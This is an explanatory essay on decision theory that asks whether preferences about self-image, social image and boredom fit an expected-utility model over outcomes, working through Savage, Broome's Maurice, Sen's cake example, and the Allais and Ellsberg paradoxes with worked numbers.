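# Do preferences about self-image, boredom and being seen as independent fit a utility-over-outcomes model?

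## Outcomes, utilities and three cases that strain them

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their actions will lead to. Economists, statisticians and philosophers share a standard version, expected utility theory. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and selects the act with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Economists have usually taken the outcomes to be material things such as money and goods. But people also choose in order to think well of themselves, to look independent in front of a friend, or to escape boredom. Theorists disagree about whether such motives fit the theory and, if they do, how much of it survives.

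### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the person can do. A state is something outside her control that affects the result, and an outcome is what the act and the state produce together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates all three with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the numbers in the cells are her utilities.

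| Act | It rains (0.6) | It does not rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. The expected utility of leaving it at home is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

The numbers carry more information than a ranking. If they were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the three outcomes would keep the same order. But taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The choice changes because the middle outcome is now a third of the way from the worst to the best, whereas in the table it is halfway. Leaving the umbrella gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so she should carry it only if being dry but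 encumbered is more than 0.4 of the way up.

Savage (1972) gave this scheme its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome, which he called a "consequence", to each state. He saw no point in distinguishing two acts whose outcomes match in every state, so a great deal depends on what an outcome is taken to include.

### What the representation theorems prove

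The numbers in the table can be worked out from the walker's preferences rather than made up. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a method for doing this in 1944, and the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explain it step by step. We assign 0 to the walker's worst outcome and 1 to her best. These two values are arbitrary, like the marks for freezing and boiling water on a thermometer. We then offer her a choice between being dry but encumbered for certain and a lottery between the worst outcome and the best, and adjust the odds until she has no preference. If she reaches that point when the lottery gives her a 1/2 chance of the best outcome, being dry but encumbered has utility 1/2.

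The method works only for someone whose preferences obey certain rules:

- She can compare any two options, lotteries included.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity).
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lotteries between A and C rank above B and others rank below it.
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third thing does not change which of them she prefers.
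- She cares about the final odds of each prize and is indifferent to how many draws it takes to settle them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences obey all of these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Their lotteries have known odds, which most decisions lack. Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences among acts alone. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she must think rain is more likely. Preferences that satisfy Savage's rules determine exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is again unique apart from its zero and unit. These preferences belong to an idealised rational agent, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic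 subjective decision theory*. Savage thought the rules were a crude theory of how people behave and valued them mainly as a way "to police my own decisions for consistency".

Savage's result requires every outcome to have the same utility whichever state obtains, so outcomes must be described in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman planning an outing who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. A bathing suit is worth more to her at the beach than at the tennis courts, so the outcome must specify where she brings it, as in "I bring a bathing suit to the beach", and not just that she has one. Savage also needed, for each outcome, an act that yields it in every state. Critics find this implausible because no act yields bliss for everyone in a state where a meteor wipes out the human race.

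Both theorems start from preferences and derive numbers that summarise them, whether or not those preferences are for pleasure. A monk who seeks discomfort has a utility function as long as his preferences are consistent. The theorems also do not show that anyone has these numbers in her head. Several philosophers have objected that one can describe the same person equally well as not maximising expected utility by attributing different beliefs to her.

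### Utility as choice and utility as feeling

Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure in the eighteenth century, and economists followed him through the nineteenth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of the idea of preference, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen took an idea of Vilfredo Pareto's further in the 1930s and argued for dropping measurable utility to free economics from hedonism. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, made utility measurable as strength of preference rather than as pleasure.

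Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, gave the two meanings separate names. Decision utility is the weight of an outcome in a person's decisions, which an observer infers from that person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has much lower experienced utility.

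People with normal memories can also choose what feels worse. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the experimenter let the water warm by one degree. The longer trial therefore involved all the pain of the shorter one, plus some more. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one. Among the 21 who had reported a clear easing of pain towards the end, 17 chose it; among the other 11, only 5 did. Participants seem to have compared their memories of the two trials and picked the less unpleasant one. The episodes were short and the participants passive, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not carry over to other situations. Still, the experiment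 is enough to show that someone's choice of a thing establishes its decision utility for her, but not whether she will feel better for having it.

### Three cases

A student can take a free test of her ability. Only she would see the result, and it would help her pick courses she can do well in. She skips it so that she can go on feeling intelligent. If the states are high and low ability and the outcomes are her marks, skipping the test looks like a mistake, because taking it would leave her marks as good or better in either state. Her ability is the same whether or not she takes it. Skipping the test protects only her self-image, which is her belief about her ability, and that belief isn't included when the outcomes are just marks.

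A diner is about to order her favourite dish when her friend orders it. She orders something she likes less, because she wants her friend to see her as independent. The two dishes cost the same and the kitchen has plenty of both. If the friend had ordered soup, the diner would have ordered her favourite. Utilities assigned only to meals cannot explain the switch, because the friend's order changes how ordering the favourite would look, not how either dish tastes. The diner cares enough about her social image, here her friend's opinion of her, to accept a dinner she likes less.

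A viewer leaves one film for another that she considers worse, because she has already seen the better one. The next day she still considers the first film better, so a table of film quality ranks her two options in the wrong order. The table omits what she has watched before. Kahneman and colleagues give a similar example, in which whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They score how each moment feels instead of scoring the activity, and compare this to how the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker redefined outcomes as combinations of past and present consumption. A similar change may well suit the viewer, who may simply enjoy a second showing less. It is less obviously right for the diner, who expects to enjoy her food less and orders it anyway.

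### Two readings of "outcome", and what is in dispute

On the narrow reading, outcomes are material or external end results, such as money, goods or who wins. On the broad reading, they may include anything the person cares about, such as feelings, other people's opinions, how a choice came about and what happened before it.

Even a purchase can be hard to explain on the narrow reading. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and more or less arbitrarily buys the red. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she refuses. If outcomes are just mugs and money, no assignment of utilities fits both choices. If the mugs have equal utility, she should take the pound, and if the red mug has higher utility, she should not have been undecided in the shop. On the broad reading, giving up a mug she owns is a different outcome from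 never having bought it, so the conflict goes away. The notes adopt this reading and count as utility everything that motivates a person, including "our image of the kind of person we want to be". For Savage, too, an outcome was anything that may happen to the person, and his examples range from money and health to the approval of friends and the will of God, so his definition covers at least the diner's case.

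A second, independent distinction is between terminal preferences, which involve wanting something for its own sake, and instrumental preferences, which involve wanting something because of what it leads to. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats the two as distinct, like two data types in a programming language. A man who gives his sister penicillin attaches utility to her living and values the injection only as a way to keep her alive.

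Disagreement about the student, the diner and the viewer comes down to three questions.

1. Are such states outcomes at all? Savage's list shows that he meant to admit them, but his theorem also asks for an act that would secure each outcome in every state, and it is hard to name one that keeps the student feeling intelligent come what may. There is also a dispute over how much detail a theorist may write into an outcome. The philosopher John Broome's character Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to home because staying at home would be cowardly. As a ranking of three destinations this goes round in a circle and breaks transitivity. With the boredom and the cowardice written in, it may not.

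2. Are they terminal? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preference, so the answer here affects the answer to the question before it. If the diner wants to look independent only because her friend will then respect her advice, the respect belongs in the table and the look is a step on the way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses being admired as a sample basic desire, on a par with freedom from pain, though purely for illustration. Evidence that people do want such things for their own sake has to come from tests of the preference itself.

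3. What does counting them do to the theory? The author of the forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that some enormously complicated utility function could model a human being, and doubts that it would be the most useful model. A commenter goes further and offers a recipe for fitting one to any agent whatever: give utility 1 to the action the agent in fact takes at each moment and 0 to every other. Everyone then maximises utility, and to say so rules nothing out. Another commenter objects that "Utilities are over outcomes, not decisions." The objection is sound as long as one can describe the outcome without mentioning the act. On the broad reading that gets difficult, because "ate the second-best dish, having ordered it to look independent" is a permissible outcome, and only one act on the menu can produce it.

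## How much may go into the description of an outcome

One can describe the diner's evening in more or less detail. A bare description of the outcome includes only the plate in front of her. A fuller one includes how she came to have it, by ordering it herself after her friend had asked for her favourite. The fullest possible description is a complete history of the world. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen called an end result alone a "culmination outcome" and an end result together with the process of choice behind it a "comprehensive outcome". One of his examples, retold in Baccelli's *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013), needs the fuller kind of description. A man reads the official newspaper if he could have bought a dissident one, but reads nothing if the official paper is the only one, because he doesn't want others to choose for him.

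Complete histories are too detailed to be useful here. Each history contains this dinner once, ordered from one menu, so no two choices ever share an outcome, and a rule about consistency between choices has no cases to apply to. The theorist therefore has to describe outcomes in less detail. Much of the argument about how much detail to include has concerned small examples in which a sensible person appears to break a rule.

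### A slice of cake

The rule is the contraction condition, or "property α". If someone would choose the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange, she should also choose the apple from just the apple and the pear. In symbols, let C(S) be the set of options she would choose from menu S. If every option in S is also in T, and x belongs to both S and C(T), then x belongs to C(S). Anyone who picks the top option on a fixed ranking satisfies this condition, because that option stays on top when other options are removed. If her choices violate the condition, no fixed ranking of the options can account for them. Transitivity is a further requirement, since there has to be a ranking before it can be transitive.

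Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his supporting example, a guest picks a slice of cake before someone else does and, out of politeness, never takes the largest. Offered slices x, y and z, in increasing order of size, she takes y. Offered only x and y, she takes x. This violates the contraction condition, which requires her to choose y from {x, y} because she chose it from {x, y, z}. No single ranking of the three slices can place both y above x and x above y.

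Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, show how to remove the breach by including what is left for the other person in the description of each outcome. From two slices, the guest now chooses "x for me and y for the other". From three, she chooses "y for me and x or z for the other". The two menus no longer share any options, so the smaller isn't part of the larger and the condition holds vacuously, meaning that it is satisfied because it doesn't apply.

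Baccelli and Mongin also mention a more drastic relabelling, by rank in size. The slices on the small plate are then labelled "next-to-largest" and "largest", and the big plate has those two labels and "smallest". Baccelli and Mongin seem to be mistaken in treating the condition as vacuous here as well, since both labels on the small plate also appear on the big one. The condition therefore applies, and the guest satisfies it by taking the next-to-largest slice each time. But the labels no longer show how much cake she gets, which she presumably cares about.

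### Two restaurants

An extra slice changes what counts as polite, but an extra option can also change a choice by giving the chooser information. In a case from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, as Baccelli retells it, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steamed fish rather than steak tartare. When he learns that the kitchen also offers frogs' legs, he takes this as a sign that the restaurant is good and orders the tartare. Like the guest, he reverses his choice when a third option is added, picking fish from two dishes and tartare from three. In Sen's version, someone accepts a slight acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

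Baccelli and Mongin describe a repair by the economist Walter Bossert, who replaces each option with the set of outcomes it might lead to. In the restaurant example, "tartare" on the short menu means "good tartare or bad tartare", while on the long menu it means "good tartare". A man who ranks good tartare above fish, and fish above the gamble, can then choose fish from the short menu and tartare from the long one without changing his ranking. Baccelli doubts that the original case was much of a counterexample, because it depends on which menu comes first. If the man hears about the frogs' legs and the waiter then crosses them off, he still knows that the kitchen is good and will presumably still order the tartare.

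The diner who wants to look independent always has the same menu, but she orders her favourite when her friend orders soup and her second choice when her friend orders the favourite. If outcomes are described only as dishes, no ranking allows both choices. A ranking can allow both if the favourite is split into two outcomes, "my favourite, chosen independently" and "my favourite, after my friend ordered it", with the second choice ranked between them. Her friend's order determines which version of the favourite is available, and she takes the second choice when only the copied version is.

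### How redescription can excuse anything

The same device works for Broome's traveller Maurice, who prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. Staying at home seems cowardly to him only when he has turned down the mountains. If we treat "home, instead of Rome" and "home, instead of the mountains" as separate outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. He ranks "home, instead of Rome" first, then Rome, then the mountains, and "home, instead of the mountains" last.

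Unfortunately, redescribing outcomes this way can make any circle of preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer and likes it when Renault is. If "Fiat, instead of Renault" and "Fiat, instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. Transitivity then excludes nothing, which is a problem for a theory of rational choice even apart from the effect on its predictions. Howard Raiffa complained of a similar manoeuvre in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

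### Three rules for telling outcomes apart

Philosophers have tried to stop this by setting rules for when two outcomes count as different. Baccelli and Mongin take three such rules from a survey by Lara Buchak. The first is Broome's own, and Buchak drew the other two from less explicit remarks by James Dreier and Philip Pettit.

- Broome's rule: two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
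- Dreier's rule: outcomes are different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other.
- Pettit's rule: outcomes are different if and only if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid.

On Broome's rule, the two versions of the diner's favourite dish are different outcomes only if she can rationally care which one she gets. Broome calls a difference that justifies such a preference a "justifier", and he ties justifiers to how good the outcome is. Maurice has a justifier if staying at home after refusing to go to the mountains really is cowardly. The diner has one only if copying her friend's order makes the evening worse for her. Someone who thinks adults shouldn't care how their dinner orders look would say that it doesn't, and that she gave up a better meal without gaining anything.

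Filipović shows how hard such questions can be to settle. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can decide whether feeling silly is a justifier only if we already know whether he may rationally care about it, which is what the rule was supposed to determine. The diner's wish not to look like a copycat seems at least as hard to classify.

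One could read "makes it rational" less strictly. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thick sense, in which someone must judge whether politeness is appropriate, from a thin sense, in which a preference only has to fit with the person's other preferences and choices. The diner is rational in the thin sense, since a wish to look independent would make sense of her two orders. Dreier objects that she may have no such wish. If she changed her order because she misread the menu, a theorist who attributes the change to concern for her image is inventing a motive to excuse her mistake.

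Dreier's rule therefore depends on what the person actually prefers, and he suggests asking her. Some of the questions are about choices that nobody could make. Maurice's new ranking is transitive only if he prefers "home, instead of Rome" to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because if the mountains are on offer, staying at home means turning them down. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and say whether he would like that better. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference. Similarly, the diner has to prefer her favourite chosen independently to her favourite after her friend ordered it. She can't choose between them at the table, because her friend has already ordered, but she should easily be able to say which she prefers.

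Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that Dreier's test can pick out the wrong preference. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to prefer "home, instead of Rome" to skiing, yet her choices make as much sense as his. Dreier could reply that in her case we should divide Rome, rather than home, into separate outcomes. Mamou answers that people would then have to check a great many imaginary preferences before they could call themselves rational. Filipović objects more simply that Herb may well have all the imaginary preferences he needs. Herb prefers "Fiat, instead of Renault" to Volkswagen and will say so if asked, so he passes Dreier's test, even though it does identify people who have no such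 preferences.

Even an honest answer may leave doubt about how the person sees her options. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish being able to tell two outcomes apart from being willing to rank one above the other. The diner might notice that she'll look like a copycat and not mind. Under Dreier's rule, the two versions of her favourite would then be a single outcome.

Pettit holds that people want properties of options rather than the options themselves. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to see a film tonight, but his mother was hoping to spend time with him, so going has one property he wants and one he doesn't. Similarly, when the diner is second to order her favourite dish, it tastes good but makes her look like a follower. The two versions of the dish differ in a property she wants, being seen as independent, so they are different outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much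 to Dreier's rule, since the properties are just her reasons for preferring one version to the other. But it may add something in the diner's case. A coat or a holiday can also make her look independent, so a theorist who distinguishes her outcomes by that property has a reason to look for the same motive in her other choices, a reason that a bare preference between two dinners would not give.

If they had to choose, Baccelli and Mongin would use Dreier's rule, or Broome's rule in its thin sense when asking the person is impractical. Under either rule, the description of the diner's outcome may include her friend's opinion if she really does care about it. Only Broome's rule in its thick sense leaves her case open, because it requires a view about what people ought to care about.

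### Broome's argument against the moderate Humean

Broome used Maurice to attack a whole conception of rationality. A moderate Humean, so named after David Hume, holds that no preference is irrational by itself and that a person is irrational only when her preferences are inconsistent with one another or rest on false beliefs. Standard decision theory fits this view well. An extreme Humean holds that rationality permits any pattern of preferences whatever. Broome argued that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one, and Mamou sets out his argument in seven steps:

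1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences over home, Rome and the mountains seem rational, but they are not transitive.
3. If we divide "home" into two outcomes, his preferences become transitive.
4. If people may divide outcomes however they like, they can make any preferences transitive, and the requirement is empty.
5. To avoid this, we must either forbid some divisions or require people to be indifferent between some of the divided outcomes.
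6. A moderate Humean cannot accept either restriction.
7. So the moderate Humean ends up as an extreme Humean.

The restrictions in step 5 have much the same effect. We can tell Maurice that staying at home is one outcome whatever he turned down, or that it is two outcomes and he must be indifferent between them. Either way, we are telling him that a particular preference is irrational in itself, which is why Broome thought a Humean had to reject the restrictions.

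Mamou rejects step 6, replying that decision theory applies only once someone has described the problem, and that it assumes the description contains everything the person cares about. When a textbook describes a bet on the colour of a ball, it assumes that the player wants money and is indifferent to colours. In a well-known experiment on a disease expected to kill 600 people, participants usually prefer saving 200 for certain to a 1/3 chance of saving everyone, but they prefer the same gamble to a policy under which 400 die. Calling them inconsistent requires the same assumption, because they must see "200 saved" and "400 die" as the same outcome.

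Maurice has to settle on one complete description of the outcomes. If the three destinations cover everything he cares about, he is irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, the longer list is the right one and he is not irrational. Mamou leaves the choice between the lists to a separate theory of representation, which doesn't yet exist. On this view, a moderate Humean can accept limits on descriptions because her Humeanism applies only after the description is settled.

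This doesn't seem to give Broome much of an answer. Filipović grants that people could no longer make their preferences consistent after the fact by changing the description. But Herb could describe his options in full from the start. He cares whether the alternative to Fiat is Renault or Volkswagen, so a description containing everything he cares about will list choosing Fiat over Renault and choosing Fiat over Volkswagen as separate outcomes. If an outside rule forbids that, the rule does what Broome said a Humean couldn't do. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean might still succeed at the stage of choosing the description. Filipović would rather give up dividing outcomes finely and accept that rationality requires transitivity in only some domains.

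### Baccelli and Mongin's test

Baccelli and Mongin think that all these rules miss the main trouble, because they take each redescription as it stands. They find three defects in the usual examples:

- Logical triviality: the redescription saves a principle by leaving it with nothing to apply to. A better one would let us derive the puzzling choice from the principle.
- Incompleteness: the theorist rewrites the one or two outcomes that cause trouble and leaves others alone, though the same feeling should affect them too.
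- Isolation: the theorist appeals to regret or politeness without using the formal theories of regret or of norms that decision theorists already have.

Baccelli and Mongin test the redescription by developing it with those theories and seeing whether the defects go away. For the polite guest, they use Bossert and Suzumura's (2008) framework. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* describes a norm that forbids certain options on each menu, leaving the person to choose from the rest. The contraction condition then covers only permissible options. The norm forbids y, the larger slice, when the plate holds only x and y, so the condition doesn't require the guest to take it. The example now belongs to a proper theory and nothing is missing from it, but the condition still holds only vacuously. Bossert's treatment of the tea invitation has the same result. Baccelli and Mongin call this an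 imperfect pass.

The economist Maurice Allais devised a harder case in 1953. A ball comes out of an urn of 100, and the bets pay these amounts in millions of francs:

| Bet | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, for the certainty, and D over C, where the chances of getting nothing are nearly equal. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this pair of choices. Preferring A to B requires 0.11u(100) to be greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and preferring C to D requires the same inequality. The pair also violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payment that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay 100 on balls 12–100, while C and D both pay 0 on those balls. On the other balls, A pays the same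 as C, and B pays the same as D.

The usual redescription appeals to regret. Someone who turned down a certain 100 and then draws ball 11 gets "0 with regret", while someone who chose D gets "0 without regret". Because these outcomes differ, the sure-thing principle no longer applies. But a person who chose A and draws ball 5 has missed out on 500, and she should regret that too. Baccelli and Mongin account for both regrets with a standard rule: for each ball, compare what the chosen bet pays with what the other would have paid, then choose the bet whose largest regret is smaller. The largest regret is u(500) − u(100) for A and u(100) − u(0) for B. The figures are the same for C and D, so anyone who chooses A by this rule must also choose C. That is consistent with the sure-thing principle but rules out Allais's combination of A and D.

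Disappointment depends on how a result compares with what the same bet would have paid on other balls. In a simplified version of David Bell's formula, a payment x is worth u(x) − d(E − x), where E is the bet's average payment and d measures the pain of falling short of it. Drawing ball 11 is more disappointing under B, which pays 139 on average, than under D, which pays 50. Baccelli and Mongin derive Allais's pair by comparing the worst result of each bet, but this step seems mistaken. C's worst result is worth u(0) − d(11), which is more than D's u(0) − d(50), so a person who compared only worst results would choose C over D.

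The conclusion holds if we weight the results by their probabilities. Let utility equal money, and suppose each franc of disappointment, measured as the shortfall from the expected winnings, hurts as much as losing 1.09 francs. Then A is worth 100 and B about 99.7, while C is worth about 0.3 and D about 0.95. The person chooses A and D, as Allais did, and so violates the sure-thing principle. Including regret in the outcomes instead preserves the principle but doesn't predict these choices. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails in this case.

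They look most favourably on a redescription of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. In the redescription, we number the balls, with ball 1 always red, and treat the colours of balls 2 and 3 as one uncertainty and the number drawn as another. We calculate the chance of winning for each possible urn, apply a curved function to it, and average the results over the urns.

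If the function is the square root, and all four urns and all three balls are equally likely, a bet on red scores 0.58 and a bet on black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. Ellsberg's choices now follow from the theory. They follow because the states are described more finely and the formula is no longer plain expected utility; the outcomes are still just money. Baccelli and Mongin take this as a reason to revise the whole decision problem when a paradox arises, including the principle under attack. To pass their test, the diner's redescription would also need a theory of how people trade meals for reputation, and that theory would have to cover more than the dinner it was written to explain.

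### Outcomes that no act could guarantee

Writing feelings into outcomes also causes a difficulty in Savage's theorem, which requires, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state. Savage needs these constant acts because he ranks outcomes by ranking acts. The walker prefers being dry to being wet if she prefers an act that leaves her dry in every state to one that leaves her wet in every state. Constant acts are easy to imagine with money, since someone could hand her 100 francs whichever ball comes up.

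Suppose a bet wins if a coin lands heads, and its outcome on tails is "disappointed at having lost". Savage requires an act that has this outcome on both heads and tails. The act cannot be a sure win, because a person who has won has not lost. It cannot be a sure loss either if disappointment means getting less than the bet might have paid, because a sure loss could not have paid anything else. Bell's formula also rules out disappointment when a bet pays the same amount in every state, because the payment never falls short of the average. The diner's outcomes have the same problem, because "my favourite, after my friend ordered it" cannot happen in a state in which her friend orders soup.

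One response is to treat constant acts as imaginary. Filipović points out that people can rarely choose them in practice, so Savage's theory already contains the kind of preferences Dreier wanted to ask Maurice about. A theorist who accepts constant acts therefore has little reason to object to Dreier's questions. But the utility of being disappointed, or of being seen as a copycat, then depends partly on what someone says about impossible situations, and no observer could work it out from her choices alone.

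Another response is to adopt Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns desirability to propositions and doesn't require that some act bring each one about in every state. The desirability of a broad proposition is the average desirability of the narrower ones it covers, weighted by how likely each is if the broad one is true. Suppose the diner assigns a desirability of 10 to eating her favourite without looking like a copycat, 2 to eating it and looking like one, and 5 to eating her second choice. If her friend has just ordered the favourite, and she puts the chance of looking like a copycat at 0.75, ordering it is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, so she orders her second choice. If her friend has ordered soup and the chance is zero, ordering the favourite is worth 10.

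This removes the need for impossible acts, but it doesn't settle how to describe the choice. Mamou again uses the example of Maurice, who is asked whether he would rather stay at home or go mountaineering. He may take "stay at home" to mean "stay at home and look like a coward", and answer on that basis. He may have misunderstood the question, but Mamou does not think that makes him irrational.

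## Wanted for its own sake or for what it brings

A theorist can include the student's feeling of intelligence in the outcomes, but whether it belongs there depends on why she wants it. If she wants to feel intelligent only because confidence helps her in exams, the feeling is a means to an outcome under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, and it should affect the calculation only by changing the probabilities of outcomes.

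If a student values confidence in her ability only because it helps her pass exams, counting it as a separate outcome can change which choice looks best. Suppose passing is worth 10 to her and failing is worth 0. If she skips an ability test, she stays confident and has a 0.8 chance of passing. If she takes it, she may lose some confidence but will choose better courses, and her chance is 0.9. Taking the test is worth 9 and skipping it 8, so she should take it. A theorist who adds 2 points for confidence raises the value of skipping to 10 and concludes that she should skip the test. He has counted confidence twice, because the 0.8 already includes its effect on her chance of passing.

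In the simplest model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, acts lead straight to outcomes, and there are no instrumental values. They appear when a planner keeps track of the steps in between, because aiming at a step that usually works is quicker than recalculating everything. Someone who wants chocolate from a shop wants to get into her car so that she can drive there, but she wouldn't rip the door off to get in. Instrumental wants also change with beliefs. A student who wants confidence only to do better in exams should stop wanting it if she learns that confident people do no better.

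### Where the model stops

Passing an exam is not a final outcome either. Savage imagined, as an extreme idealisation, a person who makes only one decision in her life, which is how to live. Any smaller problem is a "small world" cut out of that one. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The value of either car depends on what else happens, although we would normally treat the three options as definite enjoyments. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he wouldn't buy either car if he expected an illness in the family. Savage concluded that "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act", meaning that what a small model treats as a final result is a gamble in a larger one. Even a cash prize is a chance to choose among purchases.

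Whether a preference is terminal therefore depends on the model. If the student's model ends tonight, feeling intelligent can be an outcome with a utility of 8. If it ends after the exams, the feeling is instrumental, and the 8 comes from a 0.8 chance of passing, which has a utility of 10. If the model also includes her career, passing may become instrumental too.

Savage found that a model can leave out later consequences and still have sound utilities. If the small world obeys his rules, each result's expected value in the larger world can serve as its utility in the smaller one. The probabilities, however, may be wrong. Suppose Jones thinks there is a 0.5 chance of a warm summer, and that a convertible is worth 30 more to him than no car if the summer is warm and 10 more if it is cool, or 20 on average. A ticket that wins him the convertible only in a warm summer is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15.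 A ticket that gives him a 0.75 chance of winning it whatever the weather is also worth 15, since 0.75 × 20 = 15. An observer who gives "wins the convertible" one fixed utility will therefore conclude that Jones thinks a warm summer is 75 per cent likely.

A model that leaves out part of a person's situation can also make her seem to have tastes she lacks. According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, maximising expected utility within a small world need not be best when the gambles there are correlated with gambles elsewhere. The best choices may fit other formulas, including Bell's formula for disappointment. Someone who seems to avoid disappointment for its own sake may be responding to risks that the theorist left out.

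Dietrich (2018) writes in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* that outcomes ideally "capture everything that matters ultimately". Dietrich's theory allows a person's conception of the outcomes to change. The utilities of outcomes that survive the change keep their relative spacing, though their zero and unit may differ. "Feels intelligent" would not survive if a model covering a longer period split it into "feels intelligent and passes" and "feels intelligent and fails". Whichever model is used, the student wants the feeling for its own sake only if it still matters to her once the description includes everything that comes after it.

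### Valuing something as an end

Even then, the feeling may not be worth having. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two distinctions that philosophers often treat as one. The distinction between ends and means concerns how people value things, while the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing's goodness comes from itself or from another source. One of her examples, which Tucker examines in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. People who want one won't accept a plastic parka instead, even a warmer one, so they don't want the coat just to keep warm. Yet its value depends on how human bodies respond to cold, on economic conditions and on what mink symbolises, so the coat isn't good in itself.

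If utilities represent a person's preferences, they depend only on how she values things. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the examples of a miser who values money for its own sake, though its value is instrumental, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. Both the money and the bear belong in the outcomes. Thinking the student's feeling is worthless because she keeps it by dodging a test is no reason to leave it out of her table. It would be a reason for Broome, who takes utility to measure how good an outcome is, not how much anyone prefers it.

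Langton also points out that people can value something neither for its own sake nor for its effects. Rudolph, for example, values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. Langton therefore reserves "instrumental" for things that people value for their effects, so Rudolph's preference for keeping the ring is non-instrumental, and the ring counts as part of the outcome under the textbook definition. The diner may similarly value her order because it expresses her independence, regardless of its effects.

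Tucker denies that things like the coat can be good as ends. Another standard example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. If the pen is good as an end, this is because it was once useful, and it was useful because what it helped to bring about was valuable. Tucker calls the pen's value sentimental because it derives from the goodness of something else. But this dispute is about goodness rather than preferences. A collector who would pay to save the pen from a fire, and expects nothing from it afterwards, has a non-instrumental preference whatever we call the pen's value.

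### Parts of an end, and means that become ends

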